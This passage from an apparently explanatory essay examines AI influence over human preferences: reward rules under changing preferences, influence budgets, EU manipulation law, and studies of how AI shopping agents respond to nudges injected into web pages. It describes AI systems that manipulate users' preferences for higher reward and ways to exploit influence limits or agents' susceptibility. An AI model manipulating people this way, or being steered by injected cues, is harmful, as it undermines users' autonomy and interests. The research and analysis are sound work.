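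Two years later, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asked which of a person's preferences an AI should serve if they change over time and the AI can influence them. In one example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. At first he hates this and would score it at −100, but the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores every further dose at +100. An AI that adds up his scores as they occur breaks even after two doses and is ahead after three, so over any longer period it will convert him.

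Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules and found a case in which each one fails.

| Preferences the AI serves | How the rule can fail |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | The AI gains by making the person easier to satisfy |
| Their preferences at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
| Their preferences at the start | The AI can lock in wishes the person would have outgrown |
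| Those they would have had without the AI | The AI can't help them do better than that, and may still cause unwanted changes |
| Their preferences at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how these develop | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Their present preferences, one step at a time | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose the set |
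| Every set they could come to have, each served at least as well as if the AI did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

The 2022 penalty relied partly on the fourth rule. Carroll and colleagues show that rule's weakness with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. Left alone, he would keep the ambition and never act on it. An AI that serves the preferences he would have had without its influence will push him into poetry and make him miserable.

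They also point out that changing the story can reverse our verdict even when every number stays the same. If the AI had introduced Bob to exercise, which he hated at first but later loved, most people would be pleased for him. So we can't tell from the mathematics alone which influence is legitimate. This matters for Nora because the second rule counts her approval of her new life.

Later work mostly accepts that AI will influence what people want and tries to limit how it does so. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose giving an AI a budget for influence. Designers compare how a person's preferences are expected to develop with the AI and under a baseline, then cap both the total gap and how fast it can grow. The baseline can vary with the setting, so an AI tutor might be compared with a human one. Four further requirements concern how well a person's short-term wants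 fit their deeper values, whether they approve in hindsight, how accurate their beliefs are, and whether their options stay open when the AI is unsure what they want.

Kanwal and Tran also separate what an AI does from how designers and institutions set up the interaction, including the framing of options. This adds choice architecture, which the earlier work left mostly implicit, to the model. They present the scheme as a starting point and leave others to settle the baseline, the measure of distance and the size of the budget.

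Two of the requirements have gaps that a controller could use. Approval in hindsight depends on the person's final preferences, which the AI has helped to form. The budget compares expected preferences, so opposite changes can cancel out. Suppose an AI tosses a coin and then pushes Nora's politics left or right by the same amount. Her expected position stays in the middle, and the AI has used none of its budget. Designers could close the second gap by comparing the whole range of outcomes instead of the average.

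Limits can also be too strict. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that if many people use systems tied closely to their past preferences, those systems could slow changes in a whole society's values. A budget set close to zero would carry the same risk.

### Banning the technique

European Union law regulates steering by the methods a controller uses. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The system must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, someone significant harm.

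A regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone intended the harm. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a system could qualify after learning manipulative techniques in training, even though the word "purposefully" suggests that someone must have intended the manipulation. Chatbots like those of Williams and Carroll would therefore qualify if the harm were serious enough.

The requirement of harm exempts most benevolent steering. Nora has a good job and good friends, so her controller could admit to everything and still argue that nobody suffered significant harm. The paternalist pension firm would be even safer, because its letter is honest and its staff end up with savings.

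Article 25 of the Digital Services Act requires much less proof. It forbids online platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It doesn't mention intent or harm, so a feed that steered Nora for her own good could break the rule. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly because its paid blue checkmark misled users about which accounts were authentic. Deception of this kind is easier to prove than a distorted choice between honest options.

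The article covers a broad range of methods, but only on online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces, and it exempts small firms. It doesn't apply to the shops on Nora's street or the next table in the café. It also doesn't apply where the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices or data protection already do. The rules on commercial practices concern decisions about buying and using products, so they don't cover a decision to make a friend.

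The proposed Digital Fairness Act is meant to fill some gaps in consumer protection, including those around manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation. The Commission consulted the public on it from July to October 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the act's text, which will determine what a regulator would have to prove.

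Both existing laws require judging how people would have decided without the steering. This is nearly impossible to show for one person's career, but it may be fairly easy for a large platform, because a company that tests ten versions of a page and keeps the most effective one has already measured the effect. Requiring companies to keep records of these tests and hand them over might therefore achieve more than a better definition of manipulation.

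### An AI to defend each person

People might defend themselves instead of relying on regulators. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting. These users miss some useful suggestions, and they must first suspect that their opinions are drifting. Some supporters of boundaries have suggested giving everyone an AI to defend their boundary. One objection is that this would work only in a fairly equal world, since a rich controller could afford a much better AI than Nora's.

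An AI defender would have advantages. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, a 2025 study of AI agents facing manipulative web pages, notes that people often abandon a goal when an interface becomes frustrating. An AI could fill in a forty-page form to leave a pension plan without getting bored, compare a thousand tariffs, or remember that the same club has invited Nora nineteen times.

But a defender also chooses among options that somebody else has arranged. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, found that language-model agents are typically much more sensitive than people to ordinary choice architecture. This sensitivity could raise or lower the agents' earnings, depending on whether a cue was helpful.

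The task was a game that researchers had already used with people. A player chooses one of several baskets, whose contents are hidden, and can pay to reveal part of what is inside. Some games offered one basket as a default, some suggested a basket and revealed its best feature for free, and some made one kind of information cheaper to reveal.

An earlier version of the work, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), reports scores with and without the default. The default was usually a good choice, because it was the basket with the most prizes. People earned about 161 points without it and 175 with it. GPT-4o Mini went from 143, which is worse than choosing at random, to nearly 180. With the default, four of the eight models had exactly the same average score as one another, as they would if they had all accepted it every time. Accepting the default worked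 well in this game because the designers picked a good basket, but it would serve Nora badly if a seller picked the default.

Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them examples of human play, didn't solve the problem. The 2026 article reports that the newest reasoning models it tested were partly protected, but this protection required substantial computation.

### Shopping agents compared with people

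*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes ABxLab, a tool that alters web pages before an agent reads them. In each of more than 80,000 trials, an agent based on one of 17 models chose between two similar products in an online shop. The tool added a line to one of the pages, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a claim that experts recommended it. For comparison, 30 people made 1,500 choices between the same products.

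The table shows how many percentage points the added line contributed to a product's chance of being chosen, for five of the models and for people.

| Who chose | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| People | 9.9 | not tested |

Averaged over four influences (the added line, the price, the customer rating and the order of viewing), every model was more susceptible than people. People's choices shifted by about 7 points, the steadiest model's by about 13 and the least steady model's by about 31. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured, but that is too strong for the added lines alone. In the ordinary pairs, the only ones that people also saw, the added lines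 shifted the choices of 8 of the 17 models more than they shifted people's, and those of the other 9 less. The largest figures in the table come from pairs with equal ratings and prices, where people might also have relied more on the remaining differences.

Newer models have replaced all of these, but better reasoning hasn't eliminated the weakness. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), which tested six models from three companies, found that more reasoning can make agents more susceptible to nudges that work through reflection. This makes sense if such nudges give reasons, as Levy argued, because an agent that thinks longer about a best-seller badge may infer more from it.

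Instructions help a good deal. When the ABxLab researchers told agents that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the effect of the added lines almost vanished. When told that the user valued expert recommendations highly, the agents followed them nearly every time. Nora could tell her defender to ignore badges and endorsements. But the agents told to distrust recommendations relied on price and ratings instead, and a controller that runs the shop can set the prices and choose which ratings to display.

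### What a defender would need

The September 2026 study recommends that companies log their agents' choices, watch for shifts when a page changes, and have agents check important decisions against the original task before acting. It also suggests that websites add machine-readable labels to defaults and popularity badges so that agents can discount them. A law could require such labels, which would work fairly well for a preselected box, but nobody would know how to label a job offer that arrives just after a rent increase.

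If the controller lets only two of eight jobs reach Nora, a defender that reads only her messages can't tell her about the other six, however carefully it compares the two. It needs information the controller hasn't arranged, which other people's defenders might provide. Suppose ten neighbours with similar qualifications each see two of the eight jobs, picked at random. The chance that none of them sees a particular job is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, so by pooling what they see, the defenders would probably find most of the hidden jobs. Pooling fails if the controller hides the same six jobs from everyone, and it requires the neighbours to share a lot about themselves.

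Popular defenders would also be easy to study. Dezfouli's adversary had only a rough model of the people it steered, but a controller facing a defender that millions of people use could get its own copy and test arrangements on it repeatedly. Whatever worked on the copy would probably work on every customer, whereas a trick that works on one person may not work on another. Defenders that differed from one another, or that made some of their choices at random, would be harder to exploit.

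The defender would also become part of Nora's surroundings. If it decides which offers are worth her attention, its maker could take a secret commission, as the pension director did. She would need to be able to see what it had filtered out, overrule it and replace it, without relying on it to tell her when.
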